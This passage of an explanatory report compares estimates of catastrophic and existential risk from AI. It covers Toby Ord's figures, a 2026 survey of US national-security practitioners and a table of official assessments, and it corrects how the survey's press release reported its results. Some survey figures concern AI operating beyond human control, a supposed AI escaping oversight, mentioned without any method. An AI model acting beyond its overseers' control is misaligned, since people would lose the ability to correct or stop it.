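| Other dangers created by people | 1 in 50 |
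| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All causes, including some not shown | 1 in 6 |

Ord began with roughly even odds that AI able to outperform people at almost everything would arrive within the century, so his 1 in 10 risk estimate implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Someone who now considers its arrival nearly certain, but otherwise agrees with him, would put the risk closer to 20% than 10%.

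These figures are one scholar's judgments, although people sometimes quote the 1 in 10 for AI as if a research institute had measured it. Ord explains his reasons at length, which makes his book more of an assessment than a poll response, but he did not calculate the figures from a model. He warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which puts his estimate for AI anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

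In a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord described both good and bad developments in AI, including more serious attention from governments and a faster race between companies. He did not publish a new figure to replace his earlier estimate of 1 in 10.

### The 61% who saw too much risk

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues), a survey of 111 US national-security practitioners. Of these, 87% had worked in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. This is also a poll, but of people who might have to respond to a catastrophe.

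The result that got the most attention was that 61% put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. To get this figure, the researchers compared answers to two questions. The first asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. The second asked how high a risk of such a catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Both offered ranges of probability, and only 56 people gave a definite answer to both. The percentages make it possible to work out how many people fell into each group:

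| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The 61% is therefore 34 people, or 31% of all participants. The nine in the middle row might have put the risk slightly above or below their threshold. Only 45% clearly put it above, so the statement in the survey's summary that most of this group did so is wrong.

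People in the 61% did not necessarily think a catastrophe was likely, only that the risk was higher than they would accept. Someone who put the risk at 2% and would accept less than 1% is included, while someone who put it at 10% and would accept 20% is not. Of those who answered the second question, 35% would accept less than a 1% risk, and another 24% were too unsure to choose a limit.

The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), gives the 61% without mentioning that it applies to only 56 people. It also reports that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, but in the full survey, 33% is the median probability that respondents gave. Half of the answers lay between 15% and 75%. The typical respondent therefore thought this outcome less likely than not, but still a substantial possibility.

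The same people were much less worried about extinction. A majority put the chance that AI would cause it within 50 years below 1%, even though 26% saw at least a 10% chance of the catastrophe with 10 million deaths. Extinction would be a far larger event, since 10 million people are about 0.12% of the world's population. The gap between their answers on control and extinction is harder to explain. They may have been thinking of a single system that escapes, or expected humanity to survive under machines it couldn't control. The second outcome would be an existential catastrophe, so we can't infer their views on existential risk from their low estimates of extinction.

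Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. They acknowledge that this may have attracted people who already saw AI as an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, supported the project. However, nearly all the answers came in before the public learned of the summer's AI break-ins, so those incidents can't explain the level of concern.

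### Extinction, numbers and quantum computing

The documents differ most in which questions they try to answer:

| Document | Extinction from AI | Probability of extinction or existential catastrophe from AI | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Plausible to some experts, implausible to others | None | No chapter on it |
| UN panel's 2026 preliminary report | Not mentioned in the executive summary | None in the summary | Not mentioned in the summary |
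| RAND, 2024 | Considers AI as a possible global catastrophe | None | Not one of the six hazards |
| RAND, 2025 | Extremely hard, but not ruled out | None | Not one of the three routes |
| UK National Risk Register, 2025 | Not assessed | None | Not a separate acute risk |
| *Global Risks Report 2026* | Not asked | None, only a ranking by severity | A section on its risks |
| Ord, 2020 | Possible | About 1 in 10 in a century | Not on the list |
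| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Asked directly | Below 1% in 50 years, according to a majority | A possible area for funding |

The only figures in the table are Ord's individual estimate and those from the survey of practitioners. The two official assessments that examine extinction most closely conclude only that it can't be ruled out. This supports the claim that AI *could* end humanity, but none of these institutions can be cited for a particular percentage or for the claim that AI probably will.

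The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel don't discuss quantum computing, but their mandate is to study AI, so they would have had little reason to discuss it even if quantum computers were very dangerous. Ord and RAND's 2024 assessment don't single out quantum computing either, and their omissions are more informative, because Ord was free to list any danger he considered serious enough and the law behind RAND's study referred to emerging technologies in general. However, Ord's two broad categories of other and unforeseen dangers leave room for quantum computing.

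In the survey of practitioners, quantum computing appears as an opportunity. Respondents divided 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with another technology. They gave an average of 22 points to software and cybersecurity and split the rest fairly evenly among the other five, including quantum computing. The *Global Risks Report 2026* is the only document in the table that discusses quantum computing as a danger at any length. The dangers it describes are broken encryption, rivalry between states and unequal distribution of the benefits, and it doesn't present quantum computers as a cause of human extinction.
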